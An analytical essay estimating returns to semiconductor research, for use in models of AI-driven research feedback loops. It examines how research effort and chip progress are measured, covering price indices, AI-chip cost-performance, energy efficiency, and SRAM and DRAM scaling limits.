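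Research productivity can also fall when ideas are no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may shift towards defensive research, which protects their market position without improving the product, and suggest that a decline in basic research could be holding back applied work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* cannot separate these causes from discoveries becoming harder, and the essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that researchers should rule out such explanations before drawing conclusions about ideas. If chip firms became worse at research, the true β is below 0.2. Whether AI researchers would benefit depends on whether they would work under the same management.

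Guzey and colleagues combine several of these doubts in a calculation that eliminates the decline in research productivity. They first count only semiconductor research, which lowers the rise in effort from 18-fold to eightfold, Bloom and colleagues' own most conservative figure. They then halve it to allow for research on other semiconductor products, such as solar cells and sensors. Next they suppose that the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as talented people moved into software, and that this made each one a quarter as productive, which cancels the remaining fourfold increase. Finally, they assume that older and more bureaucratic firms waste half their researchers' effort, which would mean that research productivity doubled.

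They call the exercise hypothetical and say that they find a constant research requirement implausible. The result depends most on the step about talent, which has the least support. That step applies evidence about mathematically gifted young people in general to a change in ability that nobody has measured. Bloom and colleagues would add that dividing by wages already corrects for talent, because weaker researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay differs enough for this correction to work. Their example is Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average for male graduates was about $20,500.

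If the critics are right that chip ideas have not become much harder to find, returns to research are higher and the case for the feedback loop is stronger. With effort up only fourfold, the industry would have got 21.5 doublings of density from two doublings of research, and r would be almost 11.

In 2020, Böeing and Hünermund applied the original study's method to firms in Germany and China and also found falling research productivity, though they did not look at chips specifically. The blog Nintil reworked the original chip data and concluded that no plausible selection of firms gives constant productivity. For TSMC and the equipment suppliers alone, research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. The blog reported almost the same increase when it adjusted spending for inflation instead of wages, but its own inflation figure of 55.5% implies a rise of nearly tenfold.

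If density kept doubling every two years, the eightfold rise implies an r of about 3.3 for those two decades. This suggests that returns may have fallen since the 1970s, but the evidence is weak because TSMC was still a young company in 1995 and its research budget was bound to grow faster than the industry's.

### Did the research cause the progress?

An r of 5 is the ratio between the growth rates of two trends that rose together. The case study contains little more than those two rates, and such a ratio can be calculated for any two exponential trends, even unrelated ones. The feedback loop depends on what would happen to chips if companies did much more research than they otherwise would, and the trends alone are not enough to determine that.

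The ratio is most informative if the industry treated Moore's law as a schedule. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often aimed for the next doubling. If companies spent whatever they needed to reach it on time, rising effort shows how much harder each doubling had become, and smaller budgets would have meant slower progress.

But research budgets may have risen mainly because sales did. Nintil observes that the economy and the market value of successful companies grow exponentially, so research spending can be expected to do the same. In that case, companies may have spent more than the next doubling required. The eighteenfold rise would then exaggerate how much harder the work became, but the extra spending would also suggest that research beyond a certain amount achieved little.

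The worst case for the feedback loop is that density rose for reasons that had little to do with research effort, such as factories learning from making more chips. Then λ and β would both be close to zero. The two trends would still have a ratio of 5, but a thousandfold increase in AI research would hardly speed up progress. This extreme case is not believable, since nobody could have built an EUV machine without research. But production experience quite possibly supplied part of the progress, and if it did, r overstates what research alone can do.

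To tell these explanations apart, economists need cases in which research effort changed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the next chip, such as a subsidy or a collapse in demand. They could then check whether progress sped up or slowed down. The 1971–2014 study cannot show this, even for years when research spending jumped or stalled, because it assumes chip density grew 35% every year.

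## Counting the research: chipmakers, toolmakers and suppliers

Bloom and colleagues assumed that chip density grew 35% a year throughout, so their value for r depends entirely on how they counted research. Many companies do this research. Some also develop products unrelated to processors, and few publish separate research budgets for chips.

### Using patents to isolate chip research

Bloom and colleagues took most of their spending figures from Compustat, a database of company accounts. They looked up what share of each firm's US patents fell into H01L, the patent class for semiconductor devices. If 20% of a firm's patents were in that class, they counted 20% of its research budget as chip research. They smoothed the shares over several years.

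For the broad count, they applied these shares only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, and included all research spending by specialised chip firms. For the narrow count, they applied the shares to every firm. The choice makes a large difference for Intel. Bloom and colleagues found that 75% of its patents were in the semiconductor class in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so the narrow count includes about 8% of its research spending in 2010.

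In some versions they also halved the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that focus on memory or on chips for televisions and cars, such as Micron and SK Hynix. Even these firms' semiconductor patents may have little to do with processors. The table gives the results, where r is 35% divided by the yearly growth in research effort. The baseline appears to be the broad count without halving.

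| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly growth in effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and memory makers halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad, with conglomerates and memory makers halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

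The narrow count suits a study of transistor density fairly well, but it is a poor guide to computing per dollar. Patents on processor architecture usually belong to computing classes rather than H01L, so the count omits much of chip design, which accounts for more than half of the industry's research spending. The 7.3 is therefore probably too high for the feedback loop. The count also includes some irrelevant work, since H01L covers solar cells and sensors, as Guzey and colleagues point out.

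Patent shares can also diverge from spending shares. They match only if research spending per patent is about the same in every field. If Intel began to patent more of its software, for example, the semiconductor share of its patents would fall even if it did as much chip research as before. The narrow count would then understate the growth in effort and overstate r.

Halving the weight of some firms makes total effort grow faster because those firms did a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014, so the starting total shrinks by a larger percentage than the ending total. For the rise to go from 18-fold to 26-fold, the halved firms must have done more than half of the counted research in 1971.

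### Why a single company misleads

Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the research that Bloom and colleagues counted for that year. Most of the 347-fold increase in its research reflects Intel's growth from a start-up into one of the world's largest chip companies. The transistors on its early processors depended heavily on earlier research by other firms.

A later starting date removes much of this distortion. The blog Nintil, using the same data, finds that Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015. Subtracting wage growth of about 3.3% a year leaves 6.7% annual growth in research effort. With density growing 35% a year, r is about 5.2, twice the value for Intel since 1971 and almost the same as the baseline.

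The same calculation gives an absurdly high r of about 28 for AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, because AMD's spending rose only 2.4-fold over those years, barely faster than wages. AMD could keep its research budget small because it came to rely on TSMC for manufacturing. Nintil reports that AMD's processors became about six times as fast on a standard test between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast. Part of AMD's gain was catching up, and part came from research at TSMC and the toolmakers, which AMD's budget does not include.

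Intel also depended on outside research. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, describes how Intel needed other companies to develop the materials and machines for each shrink in transistor size. Partly for this reason, Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They also helped establish national and international technology roadmaps so that suppliers would know what to have ready. The research behind each new Intel processor was therefore spread over many firms, and measuring it requires an industry-wide count.

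### How the older companies changed the estimate

The estimate changed more between drafts than the fall from 25-fold to 18-fold suggests. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues put the rise in effort at 78-fold, which implies an r of 3.5. They had not yet included AT&T, IBM and 13 other conglomerates because they were still working out how much of those companies' research concerned chips.

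Adding old companies with large laboratories to the count raised r from 3.5 to 5.1. Intel's share of counted research in 1971 fell from 2.7% in the January draft to 0.4% in the later version. If Intel's own figure stayed the same, the total for 1971 became almost seven times as large. The total for 2014 grew by only about 55%, because specialised firms had taken over much of the work by then.

Omitting a given amount of research distorts r far more at the start of the period than at the end. The industry did 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so overlooking 1,000 researchers in 1971 has about the same effect as overlooking 18,000 in 2014.

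The January draft also contains counts with and without toolmakers. The broad count rises 44-fold without them and 89-fold with them, which means including them would lower r from 4.0 to 3.4. Toolmakers alone can't explain that gap, so the two counts presumably differ in other ways. To double the rise, toolmakers would have had to do more research in 2014 than all the chipmakers combined, but they did about 9% of the industry's research in 2019. If they did no research in 1971 and about 12% of the combined research of chipmakers and toolmakers in 2014, leaving them out would raise r only from 5.1 to 5.4.

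Toolmakers' research should be counted when progress is measured by transistor density, because their machines print the transistors. Bloom and colleagues see a stronger case for excluding it when progress is measured by the productivity of chip factories, because official statistics treat toolmaking as a separate industry. Even then, if toolmakers charge less than their improvements are worth, some of the benefit of their research appears as higher productivity at chipmakers.

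### What the count leaves out

Leaving out a branch of research makes the estimate of r too high if that branch grew faster than the rest, and too low if it grew more slowly. The larger the branch, the larger the error. If work that did not exist in 1971 equalled a quarter of the counted total by 2014, including it would lower r from 5.1 to 4.8. If that work equalled the whole counted total, r would be 4.2.

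Omitting design software makes r look too high because the industry barely existed in 1971, but it accounts for about 3% of research spending, and including it would lower r by less than 0.1. Research on materials and chemicals is harder to trace because much of it takes place inside large chemical companies. It has probably grown faster than average as manufacturing has come to need more specialised materials, in which case omitting it also makes r look too high. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts it at only 1% of the total, so even a serious undercount would have little effect.

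Public and shared research could matter more. The association puts pre-competitive research at roughly 15–20% of the total. Some of it happens at centres such as imec in Belgium, where chipmakers and toolmakers develop manufacturing processes together. Because imec opened in 1984, leaving it out understates the growth in research and makes r look too high. But adding its whole budget would double-count some spending, because member companies pay for part of the work from research budgets already in the count.

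Governments and universities also supported semiconductor research long before 1971. If public research equalled company research in 1971 and was about a quarter as large by 2014, total effort rose only about 11-fold and r would be about 6. If public research instead started from nothing in 1971, r would be about 4.8. Whether leaving out public research makes the estimate of r too high or too low therefore depends on how much of it there was in the early years.

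State-funded research in China has expanded mainly since 2014, so it hardly affects the baseline. In an updated count, leaving it out would make r look too high. But much of this research aims to reproduce machines and processes that foreign firms such as ASML already have, which does not improve the best chips in the world. Including all of it would lower r because of duplicated work, even if new discoveries had not become harder.

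Cloud companies raise a similar problem for recent years. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI processors for their own data centres, but their research budgets mostly pay for other things. Nintil left Apple out of its recount because Apple's chip research was hard to separate from its other research. Omitting these teams makes r look too high in any series that runs to the present, because almost all of them appeared after the baseline study's early decades.

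Counting too much research can have the opposite effect. Nintil asks whether Broadcom or Analog Devices, both in the data, has ever made a chip that appears on the Moore's law chart. Nvidia's budget includes software, and Qualcomm's includes wireless communication. If such work has grown as a share of company research, the baseline overstates the growth in relevant effort, and the true r is higher. The narrow count corrects for this but also removes relevant design work.

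None of these errors is large enough to bring r down to the self-acceleration threshold. For r to be 1, research effort would have had to rise as fast as density did, about 3-million-fold since 1971. If only 60% of research input is cognitive, the threshold is about 1.7, and effort would still have had to rise more than 7,000-fold for r to be that low. If the true r is below the threshold, the mistake must lie in the measure of progress or in the assumption that research caused that progress.

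### Wages, prices and headcounts

The wage used to convert spending into researchers matters about as much as the list of firms. If pay for researchers of a given ability rose faster than the baseline assumes, the same spending paid for fewer of them, so research effort grew more slowly and r is higher.

Far more people go to college than in 1971, so the average graduate may be less talented than before. Graduate incomes would then understate the rise in pay for a researcher of constant ability. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried adding one percentage point to yearly wage growth. Effort then grew by 5.8% a year instead of 6.8%, which gives an r of 6.0. When they used economic output per person instead of wages, effort grew by 5.6% a year, which gives an r of about 6.3.

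Adjusting spending for consumer prices instead of wages gives a lower r. In Nintil's count of TSMC and the equipment suppliers, r is 3.3 with the wage adjustment and 3.1 with the blog's inflation figure. Without any adjustment, spending rose 15-fold, which implies an r of 2.6.

Spending also includes machines and materials. A $150 million EUV machine bought for research would count as about 1,600 researchers at 2015 incomes, while a headcount would leave it out. Bloom and colleagues find that across the US economy, the number of full-time researchers and wage-adjusted research spending have followed very similar paths. They may have diverged in chip research, where machines have become so expensive. If spending on machines grew faster than spending on staff, a headcount would give a higher r.

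Using that higher figure in the feedback loop would exaggerate what AI researchers could achieve with existing machines, because it would attribute to researchers alone progress that also required more machines. Wage-adjusted spending includes both researchers and machines, so r can be scaled down afterwards by the cognitive share.

### Research spending since 2014

The baseline ends before the AI boom. By April 2026, Nvidia alone was spending about $25 billion a year on research, more than a quarter of what the whole industry spent in 2019.

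Sales give a rough idea of how much the rest of the industry could afford to spend on research. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) reports that worldwide chip sales grew from $139.0 billion in 2001 to $630.5 billion in 2024, or 6.8% a year. They rose another 26% the next year, to $795.6 billion (LaRocca, 2026). Suppliers' sales grew more slowly. SEMI (2026), an association of companies in the chip supply chain, reports that toolmakers' sales rose 15% to $135.1 billion in 2025. Sales of materials rose 6.8% to $73.2 billion, according to a separate SEMI release (2026).

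Research has probably not grown as fast as sales during the boom. A forecast from late 2024 put 2025 chip sales at $697.2 billion, and actual sales were 14% higher. Companies can't hire and train engineers quickly enough to keep research at a constant share of sales when sales rise unexpectedly.

If research spending had instead grown at 6.8% a year from 2019, the long-run growth rate of sales, it would have reached about $137 billion in 2025, 48% more than the $92 billion of 2019. If wages kept rising by 3.3% a year, the effective number of researchers would have grown by about 22%. The true increase was probably larger, because Nvidia's research spending grew much faster than 6.8% a year. Its quarterly research spending rose 58% in the year to April 2026.

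Nvidia's increase also overstates the growth in its research effort if the company paid its engineers more, because dividing by the average graduate's income would count their raises as additional researchers. Samsung's published total includes work on phones and televisions. Adding up the latest company budgets would therefore not extend the baseline, which uses patent shares to separate chip research from other work.

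Uncertainty about recent spending has a limited effect on the long-run average. Effort rose 36-fold from 1971 to 2025 if it doubled after 2014, and 54-fold if it tripled. If density kept growing at 35% a year, r for the whole period would be 5.3 in the first case and 4.7 in the second. The estimate for 2014 to 2025 alone is more sensitive. With the same density growth, r would be 5.6 if effort doubled and 3.5 if it tripled, and slower density growth would lower both figures.

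## Counting the progress: density, price, performance and energy

A chip can improve by holding more transistors, costing less, running faster or using less energy, and these have improved at different rates. Bloom and colleagues counted transistors per chip because that is the original form of Moore's law, though they mention performance per watt and the cost of information technology as alternatives. The feedback loop depends instead on computing per dollar.

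If research effort grows by 6.8% a year, r is about 10.2 divided by the number of years chip technology takes to double. The table also gives r for research growth of 10.4% a year, the rate at TSMC and the equipment suppliers between 1995 and 2015. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

| Chip technology doubles every | Growth per year | r at 6.8% research growth | r at 10.4% research growth |
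|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 years | 28% | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 years | 17% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 7% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With research growing 6.8% a year, chip technology would have to double at least every six years to reach the threshold of about 1.7 for a cognitive share of 60%.

### Transistors per chip and per area

A chip can gain transistors because they shrink or because the chip gets larger, but only shrinking them makes computing cheaper. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that the area one component occupies shrank about 400,000-fold between 1969 and 2014. Density therefore doubled every 2.4 years, which gives an r of 4.2 instead of 5.1.

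Byrne and colleagues find that Intel took an average of 2.9 years to make its smallest features 30% smaller until 1994, and 1.9 years from then until 2014. Each 30% reduction roughly halves the area of a component, so if research effort grew at the same steady rate throughout, r would be 3.5 in the first period and 5.4 in the second. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, attributes much of the industry's speed-up to a shared roadmap that set out when toolmakers, materials suppliers and chipmakers needed to have each piece of the next node ready. Better coordination can therefore raise r for a while even if ideas are no easier to find.

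Transistor density on finished chips rose more slowly than the shrinking of their smallest features would suggest. Intel's average area per transistor fell by 38% per node between the 130 nm and 22 nm nodes, short of the 50% implied by feature size, mainly because the wiring became more complex. With a new node every two years, density doubled every 2.9 years.

### Whether transistors still get cheaper

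The cost of making a transistor is the processing cost per unit area of silicon multiplied by the transistor's area. For decades, chipmakers kept the processing cost per unit area almost constant by moving to larger wafers, which produced more chips per pass through the machines. Flamm notes that the last such move, to 300 mm wafers, came around 2002. Intel expected 450 mm wafers by the 22 nm node, but they never arrived.

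According to figures Intel published in 2015, its processing cost per area rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, while area per transistor fell by 96%. The cost of a transistor fell by 14% to 22% a year. If processing cost per area had stayed constant and a new node had arrived every two years, the cost of a transistor would have fallen by almost 30% a year.

In 2012 Intel told shareholders that the cost of a transistor had fallen 8.9-fold between its 90 nm node of 2004 and its 22 nm node of 2012, but its 2015 chart showed a 3.8-fold fall between the same two nodes. The first figure implies an r of 3.9 and the second an r of 2.4. Flamm suspects that Intel had stopped averaging over real chips and switched to a theoretical measure of transistor area.

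Other people in the industry reported that the cost per transistor had stopped falling. A post on Design & Reuse (2014) called 28 nm "the last node of Moore's Law", after which transistors could still get smaller but not cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* traces the claim to a 2014 analysis by Zvi Or-Bach, whose company developed the alternative of stacking circuits in three dimensions. Milind Shah of Google later similarly concluded that the cost of 100 million logic gates had stayed flat since 28 nm chips entered mass production in 2012. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* adds that his figures put the cost at 5 nm and 3 nm slightly above the cost at 28 nm, but expresses doubt about this.

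The claim has less independent support than the number of charts suggests. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out in a conference talk, which Cadence summarised, that all the charts of rising costs came from a single report by the consultancy IBS. That report relied on a model because manufacturers publish little about their costs.

Flamm offers an explanation that fits both sides. The charts of rising costs probably include the fixed cost of designing a chip and making its masks, the patterned plates used in lithography. A set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 at the 130 nm node and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the 14 nm set adds $2,000 to $3,600 to each wafer, which costs roughly $6,000 to $10,000 to process. Spread over 100,000 wafers, it adds less than $200. Transistors could therefore keep getting cheaper for Intel while smaller customers paid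 more. EEJournal (2015) quotes the analyst Linley Gwennap making a similar point.

But large customers complained too. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nm for five years, and Samsung's head of foundry marketing said that 14 nm transistors cost more than earlier ones. Transistors also became more expensive in Nvidia's AI systems. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) compares systems built on the A100 processor with those built on its successor, the H100. The number of transistors rose from 432 billion to 640 billion, while the price rose from $226,000 to $349,000 in 2023 dollars, so the price per transistor rose by about 4%. The system price also covers memory, networking and Nvidia's profit, so it is weak evidence about manufacturing costs.

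This evidence supports a sharp slowdown in the decline of cost per transistor better than a complete stop. If the decline did stop in 2012, r measured by cost per transistor would be zero since then. AI chips still kept getting better value, because designers got more arithmetic out of each transistor.

### What price indices show

Statisticians try to capture all these changes at once with a quality-adjusted price index, which tracks what buyers pay for a chip of constant quality. A matched-model index follows the price of the same product from one month to the next. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to a chip's price, and counts only the price changes over time that the features don't explain.

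The official US price index for microprocessors has been a matched-model index for most of its history. It fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s but only 3% a year between 2011 and 2015. Byrne and colleagues argue that much of this slowdown is an illusion. Intel used to cut the list price of an old chip when a better one came out, and the index picked up these cuts. Every chip that Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about a fifth of the chips introduced after 2009 did. A matched-model index compares each chip's price only with that same chip's earlier price, so it misses the gain to buyers when a better chip comes out at the old chip's price.

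Their own hedonic index controls for speed on SPEC, a standard set of test programs, and uses only prices from a chip's first year on sale. The index fell by 42% a year between 2009 and 2013. Flamm used the same Intel price lists but controlled for many technical features, such as clock rate, memory and the number of cores (processing units on the chip). His index fell by only 3.5% a year between late 2010 and mid-2014. If research grows by 6.8% a year, r would be 8 on their index and 0.5 on Flamm's.

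Flamm thinks the faster index leaves out features that affect both price and production cost. In his simulation of such a market, the true price decline was $10, but a regression that controlled only for speed estimated $75. He cites Sawyer and So, who found much slower price declines after adding technical features to the benchmark scores. The faster index also doesn't account for Intel selling most chips of a given model after the first year.

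Byrne and colleagues have a strong reply. If chips get faster while constant-quality prices stay flat, new chips must be getting more expensive, but the average list price of new Intel chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013. Their performance rose by 29% a year after 2004. Performance per dollar therefore rose by about 45% a year, which corresponds to an r of 5.5. Flamm's method may also miss some progress because it gives each processor design its own baseline price. If a new design performs better at the same price, the gain can be absorbed into that baseline, and the regression then shows no fall in price.

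The simple calculation is closer to the faster index and is probably the better guide to what buyers got for their money. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official index, has accepted part of the criticism and moved to hedonic adjustment. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) explains that microprocessor prices now change mostly when a new product replaces an old one, so the index depends almost entirely on how statisticians value the difference in quality.

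None of these indices separates the effect of better technology on prices from the effect of changing profit margins. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* suggests that shrinking margins at Intel may explain part of the earlier plunge in prices, while Flamm describes Intel's effort to raise its margins from 2010. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) lists the 42% yearly price fall and the 29% performance gain as separate improvements, but the price index already includes the performance gain, so combining the two figures would count it twice.

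### Operations per dollar on AI chips

AI developers run their systems mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, so the most relevant long series measures how many arithmetic operations per second a dollar buys on those chips. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips have become 30% more cost-effective each year, which means a doubling every 2.6 years and an r of 3.9. Epoch's earlier study, cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, found that cost-effectiveness doubled about every two years for GPUs used in machine learning. These samples are small. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* used 47 AI chips, alongside 1,948 general GPUs.

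The result depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Del Sozzo and Fleming (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, report separate doubling times for speed on 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers. They also find that prices doubled every five years. Subtracting the growth rate of price from that of speed gives the growth rate of operations per dollar.

| Length of numbers | Speed per chip doubles every | Operations per dollar double every | r at 6.8% research growth |
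|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 5.1 |
| 32 bits | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 4.1 |
| 64 bits | 2.1 to 3.8 years | 3.5 to 15 years | 0.7 to 2.9 |

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and by that measure r may be below the self-acceleration threshold. AI systems work well with shorter numbers, so the 16-bit row is closer to what AI developers gained.

### Gains that designers cannot repeat

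Part of that gain came from changes that designers can make only once or a few times. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years when the number format stayed the same. Switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, made the chips another ten times faster. Spread over 12 years, that tenfold gain shortens the doubling time from 2.3 years to 1.4.

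Neither source of this gain can add much more. Number formats are already down to 4 bits, and in Dally's example of an instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers, removing all the remaining overhead would save only 16% of the energy.

Counting only repeatable gains lowers r considerably. Epoch AI puts growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year, excluding gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, which would give an r of 2.7 before any adjustment for rising chip prices. Epoch AI's comparison of number formats gives 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, so even the rate of repeatable gains is uncertain.

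Excluding every one-off gain would be too strict, though. Processors improved through higher clock speeds until about 2004, then through additional cores, then through specialised circuits for AI. As each method ran into limits, researchers found another. Forecasters who leave out all such gains are assuming that researchers will find no more, while those who extend the 16-bit trend are assuming that researchers will keep finding gains at the same rate, even after using up some of the easiest.

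### Energy and running costs

Operations per joule measure how much computing a given amount of electricity supports. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* finds that this figure has doubled every two years for leading AI chips, which corresponds to an r of about 5. Smaller transistors account for only part of the improvement. The IRDS (2016) industry roadmap projected that each new node would cut the energy needed to switch a transistor by about 36%. At a new node every two to two and a half years, manufacturing alone would double efficiency every three to four years.

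Energy currently adds little to the cost of AI computing. The *GATE* model describes a chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second and costs around $40,000, which *GATE* converts into 10^18 operations a year per dollar. At the efficiency Rahman gives for an H100, such a chip draws about 700 watts. Running it constantly for a year costs about $500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $10,000 a year for the chip itself if it lasts four years.

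Energy would matter much more if efficiency stopped improving while chips kept getting cheaper. After four doublings of operations per dollar of purchase price, the same computing would cost $625 a year in hardware but still $500 in electricity. The total would have fallen about ninefold instead of 16-fold. But so far, energy efficiency has improved at least as fast as price-performance.

### Peak speed and delivered work

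The speeds in these series come from specifications and describe a chip that is never idle, so real programs run more slowly. On ordinary processors, additional cores speed up only part of the work because some steps must wait for others. In Flamm's data, Intel desktop processors became 17% faster a year between 2005 and 2016 at running one program from the integer tests, but about 25% faster a year at running many copies at once.

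AI work is easier to split up, but the speed of data transfer from memory often limits it. Del Sozzo and Fleming find that memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so bandwidth per dollar doubled about every ten years. For a task limited entirely by bandwidth, r would be close to 1. Using numbers with fewer bits eases this limit, because the same connection can carry more of them at once.

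The ideal measure for the feedback loop would be how much AI work a dollar buys with the software held constant, counting the cost of chips, electricity, cooling and buildings. No long data series of this kind exists, and prices for AI services cannot substitute for one because they also reflect better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that on a mathematics test, a model costing $0.10 matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. Chips do not improve tenfold in three months, so most of that gain came from elsewhere. To isolate algorithmic progress, the study divides the total price decline by the improvement in hardware, so it relies on a hardware estimate from another source.

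Operations per dollar on AI chips, at the precision developers use, are therefore the best available substitute. This measure overstates progress if chips spend a growing share of their time waiting, and understates it if sellers' profit margins rise.

### How r changed over time

If transistor counts had doubled every two years from 1971 to 2010 and then stopped growing, the average for 1971 to 2014 would still give an r of 4.6, although research had achieved nothing in the last four years.

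The last decade in the original research series is 2004 to 2014. The table applies the long-run research growth rate of 6.8% a year to several measures from around then, with earlier figures for comparison.

| Measure of progress | Period | Doubling time | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (assumed trend) | 1971–2014 | 2.0 years | 5.1 |
| Transistors per area, Intel | 2004–2014 | 2.7 years | 3.8 |
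| Transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost, Intel's 2015 figures | 2004–2014 | 4.0 years | 2.5 |
| Speed on one program | 1995–2000 | 1.5 years | 6.7 |
| Speed on one program | 2000–2004 | 2.4 years | 4.2 |
| Speed on one program | 2005–2016 | 4.4 years | 2.3 |
| Speed with all cores in use | 2004–2013 | 2.7 years | 3.7 |

By most of these measures, r was between 2.3 and 3.8, well below the headline value of 5 but still above the threshold. These values may be too high, because when progress slows despite rising research effort, diminishing returns must be stronger than the ratio implies.

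Processor speed on a single program shows how large the error can be. It grew by an average of 28% a year between the late 1990s and 2010, but that growth rate fell by about 8% a year. The simple ratio gives an r of 4.1 for those years, while fitting the slowdown with the idea production function gives an r of 1.9 if λ is 1, and 1.2 if λ is 0.5. This is a pessimistic case, because single-program performance slowed most when clock speeds stopped rising, and AI chips avoid that problem by doing many calculations at once.

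For AI chips since 2014, uncertainty about research effort matters more. Assuming the 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar held from 2014 to 2025, r was 4.2 if research effort doubled over those years and 2.6 if it tripled.

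## Comparing logic, DRAM, flash and high-bandwidth memory

AI processors need memory as well as arithmetic, and memory chips have improved at very different rates from logic chips. Logic density is still growing, but more slowly than before, while DRAM density has almost stopped growing. Flash, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives, hit a limit in the 2010s that a change of design overcame. These chips are made with similar machines and obey the same physics, so they should have progressed roughly together if returns to research were a property of semiconductors in general.

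### Logic and on-chip memory

Smaller transistors made logic denser for five decades, but the gains have slowed. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) puts the recent improvement at 30–40% every two years, so density takes four to five years to double. In 2026, TSMC's 2 nm node held about 313 million transistors per square millimetre, according to All About Industries, compared with 230 to 240 million for the competing Intel and Samsung nodes.

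Processors also contain a small amount of very fast memory called SRAM (static random-access memory). An SRAM cell usually has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter feeds its output to the other, so the pair holds its state as long as the power stays on. Because SRAM consists of ordinary transistors, it used to shrink along with logic.

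This largely ended at the 3 nm node. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node* reported that logic density rose 1.6- to 1.7-fold between TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm nodes, while the SRAM cell shrank by only 5%. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell in a second version of the 3 nm node measured 0.021 square micrometres, the same as at 5 nm.

Sources disagree about the size of TSMC's SRAM cell at the 2 nm node. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave a smaller cell of 0.0175 square micrometres, but TSMC's research page *Memory* gives 0.021 again. TSMC still fitted 10% more SRAM into the same area than at the previous node, through better design. The journalist Dave Lammers reports a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre at 2 nm and 32 at 5 nm. Those nodes entered production about five years apart, and at that pace SRAM density would take 20 years to double.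 Intel reached the same density with its own process, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025), so the slow scaling is not specific to TSMC.

*The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why SRAM scaling stalled before logic scaling did. The two inverters in an SRAM cell must match closely. When transistors are only a few dozen atoms across, small manufacturing differences make one inverter stronger than the other, and the cell becomes unreliable. Logic tolerates such differences better because each stage of a circuit restores the signal to a clean 0 or 1.

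The stall in SRAM density raises the cost of whole processors. If logic and SRAM each take up half of a chip, a 1.6-fold rise in logic density alone shrinks the chip by only 19%, instead of the 38% it would shrink if SRAM density rose as much.

### The DRAM capacitor

A DRAM cell needs only one transistor and one capacitor, so it takes up about a twentieth of the space of an SRAM cell. To read it, the chip turns on the transistor, and the charge flows onto a wire shared with many other cells. The resulting signal is weak. According to Patel, Koch and Tanj, a full cell holds about 40,000 electrons, and the wire dilutes their effect about fivefold before an amplifier at its end reads the bit as a 1 or a 0. The charge also leaks, so the chip has to rewrite every cell as often as every 32 milliseconds.

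A smaller capacitor must still hold enough charge for this to work. The amount it can hold depends on the surface area of its plates and the insulator between them. Engineers save space by building the capacitor as a tall, narrow cylinder. If they halve the ground area of a cell, the cylinder's diameter falls by about 30%, and it must be about 40% taller to keep the same surface area. The ratio of height to width therefore doubles each time density doubles. It is now approaching 100 to 1, with capacitors about 1,000 nm tall.

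Etching millions of straight holes of this shape and lining them with films a few nanometres thick is extremely hard. Manufacturers have also accepted weaker signals from cells with less capacitance. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) put the necessary capacitance at about 25 femtofarads, while Patel and colleagues describe cells with 6 to 7 femtofarads. Dayo and colleagues note that newer nodes still make DRAM cells smaller, but not cheaper.

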